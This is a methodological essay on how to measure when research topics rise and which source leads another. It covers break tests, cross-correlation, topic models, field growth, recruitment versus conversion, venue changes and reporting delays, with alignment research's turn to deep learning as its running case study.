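A search for the best break always finds one, so the analyst also needs to check that a break fits much better than no break. In the invented series, one straight line has a squared error of 157, compared with 7 for the two lines that meet in 2015. But an ordinary significance test overstates the evidence, because the analyst has tried every year and kept the best. A fairer test is to generate many artificial series with no break, search each in the same way, and count how often the improvement is as large as in the original series.

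In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) argue that major AI topics stay marginal for years and then jump. They counted topics in 80,814 papers from five large AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. In their main example, papers with "language model" among their keywords numbered under 340 in 2022, 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. The example holds up, since these papers' share of the yearly total also rose quickly, from under 4% to 8% and then 19%.

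Their method for separating jumps from ordinary growth is much weaker. They say that reinforcement learning, unlike language models, grew smoothly without a "statistically identifiable inflection point", but they report no test for one. They also count a topic as having exploded if its yearly papers reach three times the 2022 figure, but the five conferences together grew 2.3-fold by 2025, so much of that increase could come from overall growth. Reinforcement learning papers grew almost ninefold from 2017 to 2025, but their share rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%, so research focus barely shifted toward the topic.

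Khanbayov and Kurban then looked for early signs that a topic would explode, using thresholds fixed on earlier data. Of the 71 topics they flagged for 2022, 19 (27%) later exploded, compared with 13.5% of all the topics they followed. They missed 11 other topics that exploded, including interpretability, whose papers more than quadrupled. One of their criteria required a topic to be new, and interpretability dated from before 2020. A rule that requires new names will tend to miss an old topic that becomes popular, and alignment's turn to deep learning was partly such a shift.

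### Shifting one series against another

Dating two series separately and subtracting the dates uses only one feature of each curve. Another method slides one whole series along the other until they match. Shi, Nallapati and colleagues did this in *Who Leads Whom* (2010) to find out whether research grants come before papers on the same topics. They used about 471,000 abstracts of computer science papers and 17,000 abstracts of grants from the US National Science Foundation, mostly from 1991 to 2008.

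To get topics that meant the same thing in both collections, they first ran latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) on all the abstracts together. LDA finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents and describes each document as a mixture of those groups, for example 70% security and 30% networks. The analyst chooses the number of topics in advance, in this case 150.

They then averaged these proportions for each topic, collection and year:

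$$l_c(y) = \frac{1}{N_{c,y}}\sum_{d}\theta_d$$

Here $\theta_d$ is the proportion of document $d$ that is about the topic, and the sum covers all $N_{c,y}$ documents from year $y$ in collection $c$. This is a share, except that a document can count partly towards several topics.

A topic might take up 1% of papers but 3% of grants, so the next step was to put the two series on the same scale. They subtracted each series' average over all years and divided by its standard deviation, giving $\hat{l}$. Finally, they shifted the papers by $\tau$ years, multiplied the matching values and added them up:

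$$C(\tau) = \sum_y \hat{l}_{\text{papers}}(y+\tau)\;\hat{l}_{\text{grants}}(y)$$

The estimated lag is the $\tau$ with the largest total. If it is positive, papers came after grants.

Papers led on 49 topics, grants led on 67, and the two moved together on 34. Papers came two years before grants on security and cryptography, and there was no lag on mobile networks and data structures. Grants came three years before papers on neural networks. Shi and colleagues suggested that this might show the funder's high confidence in the field.

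The three-year lead is not good evidence that funders anticipated deep learning, because neural networks' share of both grants and papers mostly fell over the period. The method matches falls as well as rises, so the lead could mean that the funder lost interest first.

The overall split doesn't show that grants usually lead, either. Leaving out the 34 ties, a split at least as uneven as 67 to 49 would happen about one time in nine if each topic were a coin toss. Shi and colleagues concluded only that the lag depends heavily on the topic. They also classified all 150 topics, including some for which a lag means very little. Some topics, such as postdoctoral fellowships, appeared only in grants, and on "kernel machines" the grants fell while the papers rose.

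### Why rising trends match at almost any lag

Two straight upward lines have a correlation of 1 no matter how far one is shifted, so a high correlation between two growing topics is poor evidence for any particular lag. The invented series shows how bad this can be. Let a second series copy it exactly two years later, so that it runs 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 9, 15, 22%. The true lag is two years:

| Shift | Correlation of shares | Correlation of yearly changes | Total from Shi's formula |
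|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0.96 | 0.81 | 8.7 |
| 1 year | 0.99 | 0.89 | 6.1 |
| 2 years | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.5 |
| 3 years | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.9 |

The correlation of shares, calculated over the overlapping years, is at least 0.96 for every shift in the table. It peaks at the right shift only because the invented copy is exact. Ordinary noise in real data could move the peak by a year or two. Correlating the yearly changes instead removes much of the common trend and sharpens the peak, although changes are noisier than levels.

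The last column has a different problem. Each extra year of shift leaves one fewer pair of overlapping years to multiply, and the formula adds up the products without adjusting for this. In a rising series, the lost products include the largest ones, so the total is highest at zero shift and a real lag of two years goes undetected. This should matter less for topics that rose and fell within the period, as many did in Shi and colleagues' eighteen years of data. But if their program followed the printed formula, some of their 34 ties could be real lags that went undetected. Alignment's turn to deep learning is mostly a one-way rise, so an analyst should average the products over the overlapping years instead of summing them.

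Hu, Dong and colleagues, in *A Lead-Lag Analysis of the Topic Evolution Patterns for Preprints and Publications* (2015), also warned that regressions between series that both grow can produce nonsense. They compared 117,913 astrophysics preprints on arXiv with 166,191 papers in Web of Science, a large database of published articles, from 1992 to 2011. They removed preprints that appeared only after publication, so any remaining preprint with a published version came before it, and arXiv ought to have led on nearly every topic.

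Their results show the opposite. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of papers on each of 50 topics and dated each topic to the year of fastest growth. By this rule, journals led on 34 topics, arXiv led on 9, and 7 were ties. The most likely reason is that arXiv only began hosting astrophysics in 1992 and astronomers were still adopting it, so its counts kept accelerating whatever the topic. For research on meteorites, growth in journals was fastest in 1994, while growth on arXiv was still speeding up when the data ended in 2011, so the results table lists a journal lead of at least 17 years.

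Researchers don't wait 17 years to post a preprint. The example is useful because the true order is known, and a carefully fitted model still reversed it. The fastest-growth rule is also especially sensitive to where the data end. On the invented deep learning series, it would give a tie between 2019 and 2020, both later than the year given by any other rule.

### Comparing documents instead of curves

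Shi and colleagues planned to check their method on collections whose order was already known, such as conference papers and journal articles, since computer scientists usually present work at a conference before publishing a longer version in a journal. *LeadLag LDA*, a later paper that Nallapati also worked on, made that check with a different method. That method assumes that new ideas bring new words, or new emphasis on old ones, so it treats the collection that uses those words first as the leader.

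The simple version of this method compares individual documents. Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Exploring Topical Lead-Lag across Corpora*, built on it and set out the calculation. For each document $d$ in one collection, a program finds the most similar documents in the other, giving more weight to shared words that are rare elsewhere. The document's lead is the average gap in time, weighted by similarity $w$:

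$$\text{lead}(d) = \frac{\sum_{d'} w(d,d')\,(t_{d'} - t_d)}{\sum_{d'} w(d,d')}$$

Suppose a conference paper from 2010 resembles three journal articles, from 2009, 2012 and 2013, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Its lead is −0.2 + 1.0 + 0.9, or 1.7 years. A topic's lead is the average lead of all its conference papers.

This simple method recovered the accepted order of conference papers and journal articles from the Association for Computing Machinery. *LeadLag LDA* then introduced a more elaborate topic model and validated it against the simple method, so the known case supports the elaborate model only indirectly. Getting the order right is also an easier test than getting the length of the lag right. For other types of documents, the order is less settled but still plausible. In *Jointly Dynamic Topic Model for Recognition of Lead-lag Relationship* (2021), the words "sparse" and "dimensional"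 rose in journals almost three years before they rose in graduation theses, roughly as expected if students take up topics from the journals.

Comparing documents avoids the problem of matching two smooth trends, but the age of each collection can bias the result. If the matches were random, the average lead would equal the difference between the collections' average dates, and the more recent collection would seem to follow. Weak matches push the result toward that difference, so alignment papers, which are mostly recent, could seem to follow an older forum archive even if neither led the other.

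Liu and colleagues also found that the lead switched between grant proposals and papers over time on most topics in scientific visualisation. On one topic, proposals mostly led from 2000 to 2008. Its keywords were about rendering on specialised hardware, and many of the proposals asked for money to buy equipment. There was a good reason for grants to come first on this topic, since researchers couldn't start without the machines. A single lag for the whole period would have hidden both the change in lead and the reason for it.

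### From timing to influence

Even a well-measured lag doesn't show that one series influenced the other. Suppose a new language model comes out in May, forum users write about it in June, and researchers publish experiments on it a year later. Posts will lead papers by a year, even if none of the researchers reads the forum. The release prompted both, and papers take longer to produce. If a funder also responded to the release, its grants would form a third series with its own delay.

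Statisticians sometimes use a stricter test, the Granger causality test, to check whether past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past allows. Nine yearly points are far too few for this test, and two series can pass it merely because they respond to a common cause with different delays. Individual records, such as a paper that cites a forum post or acknowledges a grant, are better evidence. But they show only that the authors knew of the source or received the money, not what they would have done otherwise.

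### How far ahead was the money?

Gracia's comparison of funders shows how much a lead can change when somebody checks the names and dates behind it. Gracia's company, Loxyn, built a program that scans PubMed and lists twenty topics a year that it expects to grow. Loxyn sells these lists and hasn't published how the program works, and Gracia has a financial interest in the company. For 2017 to 2022, the lists include 63 distinct topics whose literature at least tripled within three years and reached 100 papers. Gracia looked up when each of eight funders first named each topic in a grant, and compared that date with the topic's first appearance on a list.

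The result measures how far funding leads a list of topics drawn from papers. Because a topic must already have some papers to get onto the list, this is not a lead over the papers themselves. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had the largest lead, at a median of 87.6 months, or more than seven years. But the calculation had dated each project to its first year while using text from later renewals, so a project that began in 2010 and was renewed in 2020 could carry a 2020 abstract under a 2010 date. When Gracia gave each yearly record its own date and text, the lead fell to 57.6 months. Leaving out two short acronyms, which could match unrelated names, reduced it to 52.6 months, 40% below the original figure.

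The acronyms mattered for other funders too:

| Funder | Topics funded before listing (of 63) | Median lead | Without short acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, with corrected dates | 56 | 57.6 months | 52.6 months |
| Wellcome, a British medical charity | 23 | 43 months | 38 months |
| Gates Foundation | 8 | 26 months | 20.5 months |

The medians cover only the topics that the funder named first, so they cannot be negative. Wellcome funded 23 of the 63 topics before they reached the list. It did not come first on most of them, so "Wellcome leads by 43 months" would be a misleading summary. A median over all the topics, counting later grants as negative leads, would be fairer, but it would need some way to include topics that the funder never named.

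Checks on names also removed an apparent lead in the other direction. At first, the lists seemed to have beaten several funders to a good number of topics:

| Funder | Topics listed before funding, first count | After checking other names |
|---|---|---|
| French National Research Agency | 22 | 7 |
| Wellcome | 20 | 6 |
| UK Research and Innovation | 11 | 3 |
| European Commission | 11 | 3 |

Much of the difference came from topics whose names had changed. Wellcome had funded work on the bacterium *Clostridium difficile* before biologists renamed it *Clostridioides difficile*, and a search for the new name missed those grants. Gracia had decided in advance to claim a lead over a funder only if at least ten topics supported it, and after the check no lead had that much support.

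No topic clearly reached the list before it received a grant from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg. Six topics still appeared to have done so, but four of them were listed before 2018, when the initiative's published grant records begin, so any earlier grants would be missing. The other two were listed in the same year as a grant, and the initiative gives only the year of each grant, so their order is unknown.

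These corrections are fairly credible because several went against the company's interest by removing leads its product had seemed to have. The remaining leads are less secure because nobody has checked by hand whether the matched grants are about the topics, and the matching misses grants that describe an idea without naming it. Missed grants would make the funders look later than they were, and false matches would make them look earlier, so the size of the true lead is uncertain.

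## How field growth and changes of venue distort the lag

Every dating rule treats a change in a topic's numbers as a change in researchers' interest, but the numbers also change when the field grows, when people write more or move to another website, and when a database adds older work. All of these changes happened in alignment research between 2015 and 2026, and some can move a measured lag by years.

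### Counts against shares

Suppose that 5% of a forum's posts are about deep learning every year, while the forum grows from 100 posts a year to 400:

| Year | All posts | Posts on deep learning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 2 | 160 | 8 | 5% |
| 3 | 240 | 12 | 5% |
| 4 | 400 | 20 | 5% |

An analyst who dates the shift to the first year with at least 10 posts will choose year 3, although attention hasn't moved. If a topic's share stays constant, its count reaches a threshold $K$ after

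$$t = \frac{\ln(K/n_0)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years, where $n_0$ is the count at the start and $g$ is the field's yearly growth. With the share fixed, growth alone determines the date.

Two venues that grow at different speeds will show a lag between them even if nobody's interest has changed. Suppose a topic starts with 5 papers a year in both cs.AI and cs.LG and keeps the same share of each. If cs.AI grows 47% a year and cs.LG 18%, as Contaldi estimated, the topic's yearly count reaches 10 after 1.8 years in cs.AI and 4.2 years in cs.LG. Machine learning researchers would seem to be 2.4 years behind.

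When the share really is rising, growth in the field can shorten or lengthen the lag, depending on which threshold dates the shift. The invented series in the previous section rose from 2% of papers in 2012 to 38% in 2020. If the field produces 100 papers every year, the count passes 10 in 2017 and half its final level in 2018. If the field starts at 100 papers and grows by 30% a year, the count passes 10 a year earlier, in 2016, and half its final level a year later, in 2019.

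Shares avoid these errors, but they don't show how much work on a topic exists. If a theory programme produces 30 papers a year while its field grows from 100 papers a year to 1,000, its share drops from 30% to 3%, though it is just as active. Growth also tends to make the first mention of a topic appear earlier. If 1% of a field's papers are on a topic, a field with 20 papers a year has an 18% chance of producing at least one in any given year, and a field with 200 has an 87% chance. It's best to publish the share, the count and the total together.

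### Stayers and entrants

Even an accurate share can give the wrong idea of what people did. For example, a field might have 18 theorists and 2 machine learning researchers. If another 80 people join, 72 of them to work on machine learning, the machine learning share rises from 10% (2 of 20) to 74% (74 of 100), even though none of the original 20 people changed direction.

To separate conversion from recruitment, an analyst has to divide people into stayers, who were in the field throughout the period, entrants, who joined during it, and leavers. The change in the share of people working on machine learning is then

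$$p_1 - p_0 = \underbrace{(p_1^S - p_0^S)}_{\text{conversion}} + \underbrace{e\,(p_1^E - p_1^S)}_{\text{recruitment}} + \underbrace{x\,(p_0^S - p_0^X)}_{\text{departures}}$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares at the start and end, and $S$, $E$ and $X$ mark the shares among stayers, entrants and leavers. Entrants are a fraction $e$ of the final field, and leavers were a fraction $x$ of the original one. In the example, conversion and departures contribute nothing, so recruitment accounts for the whole change, 0.8 × (90% − 10%) = 64 percentage points.

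Real fields are usually mixed. Suppose that these are the figures instead:

| Group | People | On machine learning at the start | On machine learning at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers | 4 | 0 | – |
| Stayers | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| Entrants | 24 | – | 18 |

The share rises from 2 in 20 (10%) to 26 in 40 (65%). Only 6 people converted, while 18 joined to do machine learning, yet the formula attributes 37.5 percentage points of the rise to conversion, 15 to recruitment and 2.5 to departures.

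An analyst could equally well compare each group with the original 10% and weight the difference by the group's size in the final field. Entrants then account for 39 points and stayers for 16, so the change appears to be mostly recruitment. Both splits add up to 55 points. The formula estimates what would have happened if the newcomers had been like the stayers, while the alternative shows who makes up the new majority. A claim that recruitment explains "most" of a shift therefore means little unless the method is stated. It is clearer to report each group's share working on machine learning, which rose from 12.5% to 50% among stayers and was 75% among entrants.

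These calculations need a list of everyone in the field in each period, with one identity per person across usernames and paper bylines, and a topic for each person's work. They also need a rule for when somebody has left, such as three years without a post or paper. Under that rule, nobody can tell who left in 2025 until 2028, because people who publish infrequently can look as if they have left. Everyone looks like an entrant in the first year of data, so the records should start several years before the period of interest.

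Whether recruitment should count as a shift in the field depends on the question, and it should count if the question is what alignment research consists of. Fields often change through recruitment, and a student who chooses interpretability over decision theory is as much a part of the change as a professor who switches. Recruitment matters a lot in a fast-growing field. If the field grew by 21% a year, the rate estimated for technical safety staff, people who had joined within the past four years would make up more than half of it, even if nobody left.

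A measure of how quickly alignment researchers responded to AlphaGo or GPT-3 shouldn't count recruitment, because the new entrants weren't yet in the field when those systems appeared. In the field of 20, the original members never responded, but a series for the whole field would still show a response date and a lag.

In an intermediate case, existing members chose the entrants, by advertising for machine learning engineers or by funding only deep learning projects, as Open Philanthropy did in its 2021 call. Recruitment is then evidence that the members who hired or funded the entrants had changed their minds, even if those members kept working on theory.

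Some entrants haven't changed subject either. A researcher who has studied adversarial examples for years may start to call the work "alignment" because the word has become common or a grant is available. Deep learning's share of alignment papers then rises, although neither the newcomer nor the existing alignment researchers have changed what they work on. To detect this, an analyst can compare entrants' first alignment papers with their earlier papers. If the abstracts differ mainly in their opening sentences, the field has expanded to include work the entrants were already doing.

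### More papers per person

Counts of papers and posts also depend on how much each person writes. If a fraction $a$ of researchers work on deep learning and write $r_D$ papers a year each, while the others write $r_T$, deep learning's share of papers is

$$s = \frac{a\,r_D}{a\,r_D + (1-a)\,r_T}$$

Suppose half the researchers work on deep learning and half on theory, and each writes two papers a year. Deep learning's share of papers is then 50%. If AI tools let deep learning researchers write six papers a year and theorists three, the share rises to 67%, even though nobody has switched topics. If the two rates were reversed, it would fall to 33%.

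AI tools have made this a serious problem for any series that runs past about 2023. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Growth averaged about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools and writes that preprint servers in general are receiving more submissions per author. *Wrap of 2025* (engrXiv, 2025) reports that engrXiv, a smaller server for engineering, posted nearly 1,200 preprints in 2025, up from about 640 in 2024, partly because the server had become better known and partly because of AI-generated spam.

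On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, and rejected papers count towards the limit. October still set a record of 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A research group can presumably get round the cap by having different co-authors submit. But the cap delays some papers by people who work alone, so monthly counts from October 2026 onwards aren't quite comparable with earlier ones.

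The inflation differs between fields, so an analyst can't correct for it by dividing recent counts by a constant. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reported from arXiv's figures that submissions to cs.AI grew more than sixfold from 2024 to 2026, while other categories roughly doubled. If the number of alignment papers had tripled over those two years, their share would have fallen by about half measured against cs.AI but risen by about half measured against a typical category. In *Looks Like it is Happening…*, Woit (2026) found only about 13% more new papers in theoretical high-energy physics in January 2026 than a year earlier.

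Programs that detect AI-written text can help a little. Using one such detector on titles and abstracts, *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* flagged 2.7% of ordinary computer science papers from 2023 and 23.3% of those from 2025. For review papers, the figures were 7.4% and 43.3%. When run on the full text of the flagged papers, the detector flagged only 58% of them again, so many authors had probably used AI mostly for the abstract. Some flagged papers might also have been written without AI, but with worse grammar. Removing all flagged papers would therefore remove real work, while keeping papers whose authors used AI to run the experiments but wrote the text themselves.

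Papers are the weakest evidence of attention when they took almost no attention to write. A physicist commenting under Woit's post described one group of authors who had produced four plainly AI-generated papers in a month, all in different fields. In a count of papers, these would look like four new interests.

Counting distinct authors is better than counting papers, but AI can inflate the number of authors too, by letting people with no background in a subject produce a paper on it. A stricter check is to follow only people who had published on alignment before 2023 and weight them equally. Another option is to count papers accepted at conferences, where limited space restrains the inflation, though the mix of topics then depends on reviewers' preferences as well as on what researchers do.

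### Where alignment researchers posted

When some researchers move to a new venue, those who stay behind are rarely representative of the field, so the move can look like a change in research subject. Alignment researchers have changed venues unusually often.

On 18 March 2015, MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, the predecessor of the Alignment Forum, for technical discussion of its research agenda (MIRI, *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). Any theorists who started posting there instead of on LessWrong reduced the share of LessWrong posts about theory a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. This would have made the turn away from theory look earlier than it was to someone reading LessWrong at the time.

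LessWrong was also losing writers to personal blogs in those years. A new team rebuilt the site, opened it as a public beta in September 2017 and moved it to the main address in March 2018. Some months later, one reader of the activity charts found it curious that the relaunch had barely changed them, while the team thought the effect was clear in several measures, though weaker in the number of comments. To the extent that the relaunch brought writers back, it makes interest that had been growing elsewhere seem to start in 2017 or 2018, which lengthens the measured lag after AlphaGo.

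The Alignment Forum followed later in 2018, and its first months are a poor guide to what researchers cared about. The old forum had covered agent foundations. Arnold said the new one would have a wider scope because the AI landscape had shifted and researchers with other approaches needed to talk to each other. A series that spans both forums will therefore show machine learning posts arriving in 2018, regardless of when their authors became interested. The wider scope is decent evidence that the organisers had noticed a shift by then, but it also lengthens the lag.

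The beta opened on 10 July 2018, according to the EA Forum's entry on the site. That day, participants in a MIRI summer programme wrote up their ideas, and *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* lists the 28 resulting posts. A similar exercise the year before had produced about two. The 34 people who answered a survey of beta invitees expected to write about one post a day between them, so the writing day produced roughly a month's worth at that rate. After the official launch in October, the organisers released about one post a day from three prepared series, starting with a series on embedded agency, a topic in agent foundations. An analyst looking at monthly shares for 2018 would see theory surge in July and November because of these two scheduling decisions.

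Habryka announced that the team had also imported all the old posts from MIRI's forum, which was about to close. The team had already copied over some older LessWrong posts that seemed to fit, and members could promote others at any time. The early years of the Alignment Forum's archive therefore combine everything from MIRI's theory forum with the LessWrong posts that people later chose to include. Since Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, a download of LessWrong today should contain theory posts from 2015 to 2018 that its readers never saw there at the time. This would conceal the 2015 move and make LessWrong look more theoretical in the years around AlphaGo. arXiv, by contrast, counts imports separately. *Monthly Submissions* (2026) lists 2,431 articles migrated from elsewhere and 2,980,812 submitted directly by 12 March 2026.

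Meanwhile, some labs' research moved to company websites. DeepMind's safety team started its own blog in September 2018. Distill stopped accepting papers in July 2021, and since December 2021 Anthropic's interpretability team has published many of its main results on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Nearly all of this work is about trained networks, so a count of arXiv papers or forum posts that leaves out company sites understates deep learning's share, particularly in later years, and makes the turn to deep learning look later or smaller than it was.

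In computer science, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers on 31 October 2025 unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review (*Attention Authors* (2025)). According to 404 Media, arXiv complained that many of the reviews amounted to annotated bibliographies. Reviews make up about half of the papers in cs.CY (Computers and Society) but only 6% of those in cs.LG (Machine Learning), so the rule removes a much larger share of cs.CY papers. Suppose alignment researchers write 40 papers a year for cs.CY and 60 for cs.LG, with the same proportions of reviews. Without the reviews, arXiv would have 20 and about 56, and machine learning's share would rise from 60% to 74%. The true effect should be smaller, because reviews that pass peer review can still appear on arXiv some months later. Others will go elsewhere, such as the Stanford Digital Repository,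 which invited Stanford authors affected by the rule to post their preprints there.

The newest venue may have the opposite effect. Its announcement, *An Alignment Journal*, promises fast peer review for foundational alignment research that existing journals and conferences serve badly. The project evidently existed by April 2026, when The Unjournal's *Team Discussion* (2026) asked how to avoid duplicating its work. A second post about the journal lists online forums among the places where such research now appears. If theorists start turning forum posts into journal articles, theory's share of papers will rise from 2026 onwards even if interest in theory hasn't, and an idea from 2022 may be dated 2026.

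#### Following people instead of websites

The best protection is to follow the same authors wherever they publish. Suppose ten people each write two forum posts a year, and five of the people write about theory while the other five write about trained models. A company then hires the five who study trained models, and they now post only on its blog. The share of forum posts about trained models falls from 50% to zero, but searching both sites for all ten names still gives 50%.

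A series that follows a fixed group of authors leaves out people who join the field later, and the group shrinks as members leave, so an analyst also needs a series that adds new authors each year. If both series rise, people already in the field were changing direction. If only the second rises, newcomers were responsible.

Combining venues creates duplicates, since the same work may appear as a forum post, a company blog post, a preprint and a conference paper. A program can match titles, authors and similar passages, and a person should check the doubtful pairs. The merged record should keep the earliest date, to measure when the idea appeared, and every later date, because the gap between the post and the paper is one of the lags of interest.

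Comparing two sources makes sense only for years when both existed and accepted the same kind of work. The Alignment Forum can't lead or follow arXiv before July 2018, even if its imported posts have earlier dates. For earlier years, the comparison has to use LessWrong and MIRI's old forum together, from copies made at the time if any survive.

### Late and changing records

Some distortions come from the database rather than the field. Reporting delay, the time between an item's date and its appearance in a database, makes counts for recent periods too low, so a recent rise can look like a plateau or a fall.

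The usual correction relies on how complete earlier years were at the same age. If $n_t$ is the number of papers currently listed for year $t$, and years of that age have typically been a fraction $C$ complete, the estimated final total is

$$\hat{N}_t = \frac{n_t}{C}$$

Suppose somebody has saved a copy of a database every December. The copies show that papers from a given year have usually reached 60% of their final number by the end of that year and 90% a year later. At the end of 2025, the figures might be:

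| Year of papers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed at the end of 2025 | 110 | 108 | 72 |
| Usual completeness at this age | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| Corrected total | 110 | 120 | 120 |

The correction removes the apparent fall of a third from 2024 to 2025, but it is rough. If completeness at the end of the first year has varied between 50% and 70%, the total for 2025 could be anywhere from 103 to 144.

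Shares need the correction too if topics arrive at different speeds. If a database picks up 80% of deep learning papers but only 40% of theory papers within the year, equal numbers of each will appear as a 67% share for deep learning until the missing papers are added. Estimating completeness separately for each topic corrects this. The estimates assume that papers still arrive as quickly as they used to, which may no longer be true for arXiv. In *9th of July 2026* (2026), an author whose preprint was still on hold after a few days suspected that the moderation queue had grown. Some databases also have no earlier releases from which to estimate completeness. The first release of Riedel and Deibel's database showed safety papers falling from 2019 to 2020, but nobody could check how complete the counts for earlier years had been at the same age.

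Incomplete periods are an extreme case of the same problem. *Authors and titles for October 2025* (2025), an arXiv listing, has 15,237 entries in computer science. A copy of *Authors and titles for January 2026* (2026), saved before the month ended, has 10,471, so the apparent fall of 31% comes from comparing a full month with a partial one.

A database can also make recent months look too high. Woit's post originally reported that the number of papers in theoretical high-energy physics on arXiv had nearly doubled, and speculated about AI. The search had used arXiv's default setting, which dates each paper by its latest version:

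| Period | By latest version | By original submission |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 780 | 815 |
| December 2025 | 1,192 (+53%) | 855 (+5%) |
| January 2025 | 659 | 544 |
| January 2026 | 1,137 (+73%) | 617 (+13%) |

Readers pointed out the mistake, and Woit corrected the post. Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, had an AI tool repeat the searches with the original dates and found that the doubling largely went away. Many authors revise a paper soon after posting it and again after journal review. A paper from December has usually had only the early revision by February, so it still counts towards the winter. A year later, the second revision will have moved it to some other month. Fowlie (2026) simulated papers arriving at a steady rate with revisions like these, and the latest months still showed a surge.

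An analyst who repeated the search in 2028 would find this kind of surge in 2028 instead. Old papers also move to later years, which lengthens any lag measured from a fixed event. Riedel and Deibel's rule of redating preprints when they are published has the same effect.

All these checks depend on having old copies of the data. Tags, grant totals and paper dates can change after an analyst has used them, and even arXiv, which rarely removes anything, has deleted 156 articles. Before using a database that its owners keep updating, an analyst should save the raw file with the date and time of the download and the exact search that produced it. Others can then tell whether a different result comes from a different method or different data. Comparing two copies taken a year apart also shows which records arrived late, so the analyst can correct for reporting delay next time.

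### Which way each distortion moves the lag

The table assumes that the lag runs from a fixed event, such as AlphaGo, to the rise in deep learning's share of alignment research.

| Distortion | Effect on the measured lag | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Field growth, when using counts | Shortens it with a fixed threshold, lengthens it with half the final level | Plot the share and the total beside the count |
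| Recruitment of machine learning researchers | Shortens it | Date the shift among stayers alone |
| Existing work relabelled as alignment | Shortens it | Compare entrants' papers from before and after they joined |
| AI tools that raise output | Either way, depending on whose output rises more | Follow authors who published before 2023, with equal weight |
| Theory moving from LessWrong to MIRI's forum in 2015 | Shortens it on LessWrong | Count both forums together |
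| LessWrong's relaunch in 2017–2018 | Lengthens it | Add the same authors' personal blogs |
| The Alignment Forum's wider scope from 2018 | Lengthens it | Look for the same authors' earlier work elsewhere |
| Theory posts imported into earlier years | Lengthens it | Mark imported posts and rerun without them |
| Laboratory work on company sites | Lengthens it | Follow the same authors across venues |
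| arXiv's 2025 rule on reviews | Slightly lengthens it with half the final level | Remove reviews from every year |
| Forum theory republished in the Alignment Journal | Shortens it with half the final level | Merge duplicates and keep the earliest date |
| Late tagging of old posts | Shortens it through hindsight, lengthens it through missing tags | Read a random sample from each year |
| Reporting delay | Lengthens it for a recent rise in counts | Compare with earlier years at the same age |
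| Dating papers by their latest version | Lengthens it | Use the original submission date |

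## The turn to deep learning, read from each indicator

Most records that could date alignment's turn to deep learning either start too late or don't separate theory from work on trained networks. The table gives the best available dates from each indicator. "Gap" means no published series supports a date.

| Indicator | Earliest sign | Change plain by | Source | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
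| Forum posts | July 2018, when the Alignment Forum opened with a wider scope than its predecessor | Gap | Arnold | Reflects the organisers' plans, not a count of posts |
| Papers across databases | About 2015 | About 2017 | Toner and Acharya | Mostly adversarial examples, a topic that began within deep learning |
| Conference papers | Before 2020 | 2020 | *Whose Safety?* | The series starts in 2020, with only 34 safety papers that year |
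| Grants | October 2021 (call for proposals) | April 2022 (awards) | Open Philanthropy | One funder, whose earlier general support had no stated topic |
| Job postings | December 2015 | Gap | Future of Humanity Institute | The advertisement accepted machine learning or mathematics |
| Staff counts | Gap | Gap | The 2025 count of safety staff | Gives each organisation its present topic in every earlier year |
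| Co-authorship | June 2016 | Gap | Orseau and Armstrong | The joint paper is theoretical |

The earliest signs of the turn to deep learning date from about 2015 to October 2021, depending on the indicator. Four of the seven indicators have no date by which the change is clear. The missing date for forum posts matters most, because theorists published mainly on forums. It is also the easiest to establish, since anyone can download the posts and their tags.

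### Agendas and announcements

Research agendas and strategy updates can serve as a check on the counts. They have exact dates and give reasons, though only those of the people who wrote them.

MIRI released its technical agenda on 23 December 2014, two years and two months after the ImageNet result. The agenda was "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). Its main problems, none of which requires a trained network, were decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved or refuted) and Vingean reflection (how an agent can reason about one smarter than itself).

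In their agenda, which Open Philanthropy hosts as *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, Soares and Fallenstein argue that most alignment work is hard to begin without a working design for a smarter-than-human system. They therefore chose problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face, so they hadn't necessarily overlooked deep learning. The agenda records what two people thought most useful to work on in 2014, but we can't tell from it how many others in the field agreed.

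On 4 May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced that half its team would spend at least a year on a new machine learning programme. The August 2016 strategy update (MIRI, 2016) only repeated this news, so the lag after AlphaGo's win became public is just over three months, not the seven months calculated earlier from the August update. However, the May announcement doesn't mention AlphaGo and gives the reason as "recent years' impressive progress in deep learning", which suggests that the interest had been building for longer.

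The programme had eight problems. One was how to build a classifier that notices when its training examples don't settle how to classify a new case, for instance because every photograph with a tank was taken on a cloudy day and every one without a tank on a sunny day. Another was how to train a system to report on its actions in a way that helps a person judge them. MIRI expected the work to be theoretical. An analyst who coded the agenda by subject would record a turn to machine learning in 2016, while one who coded it by method would record more theoretical work.

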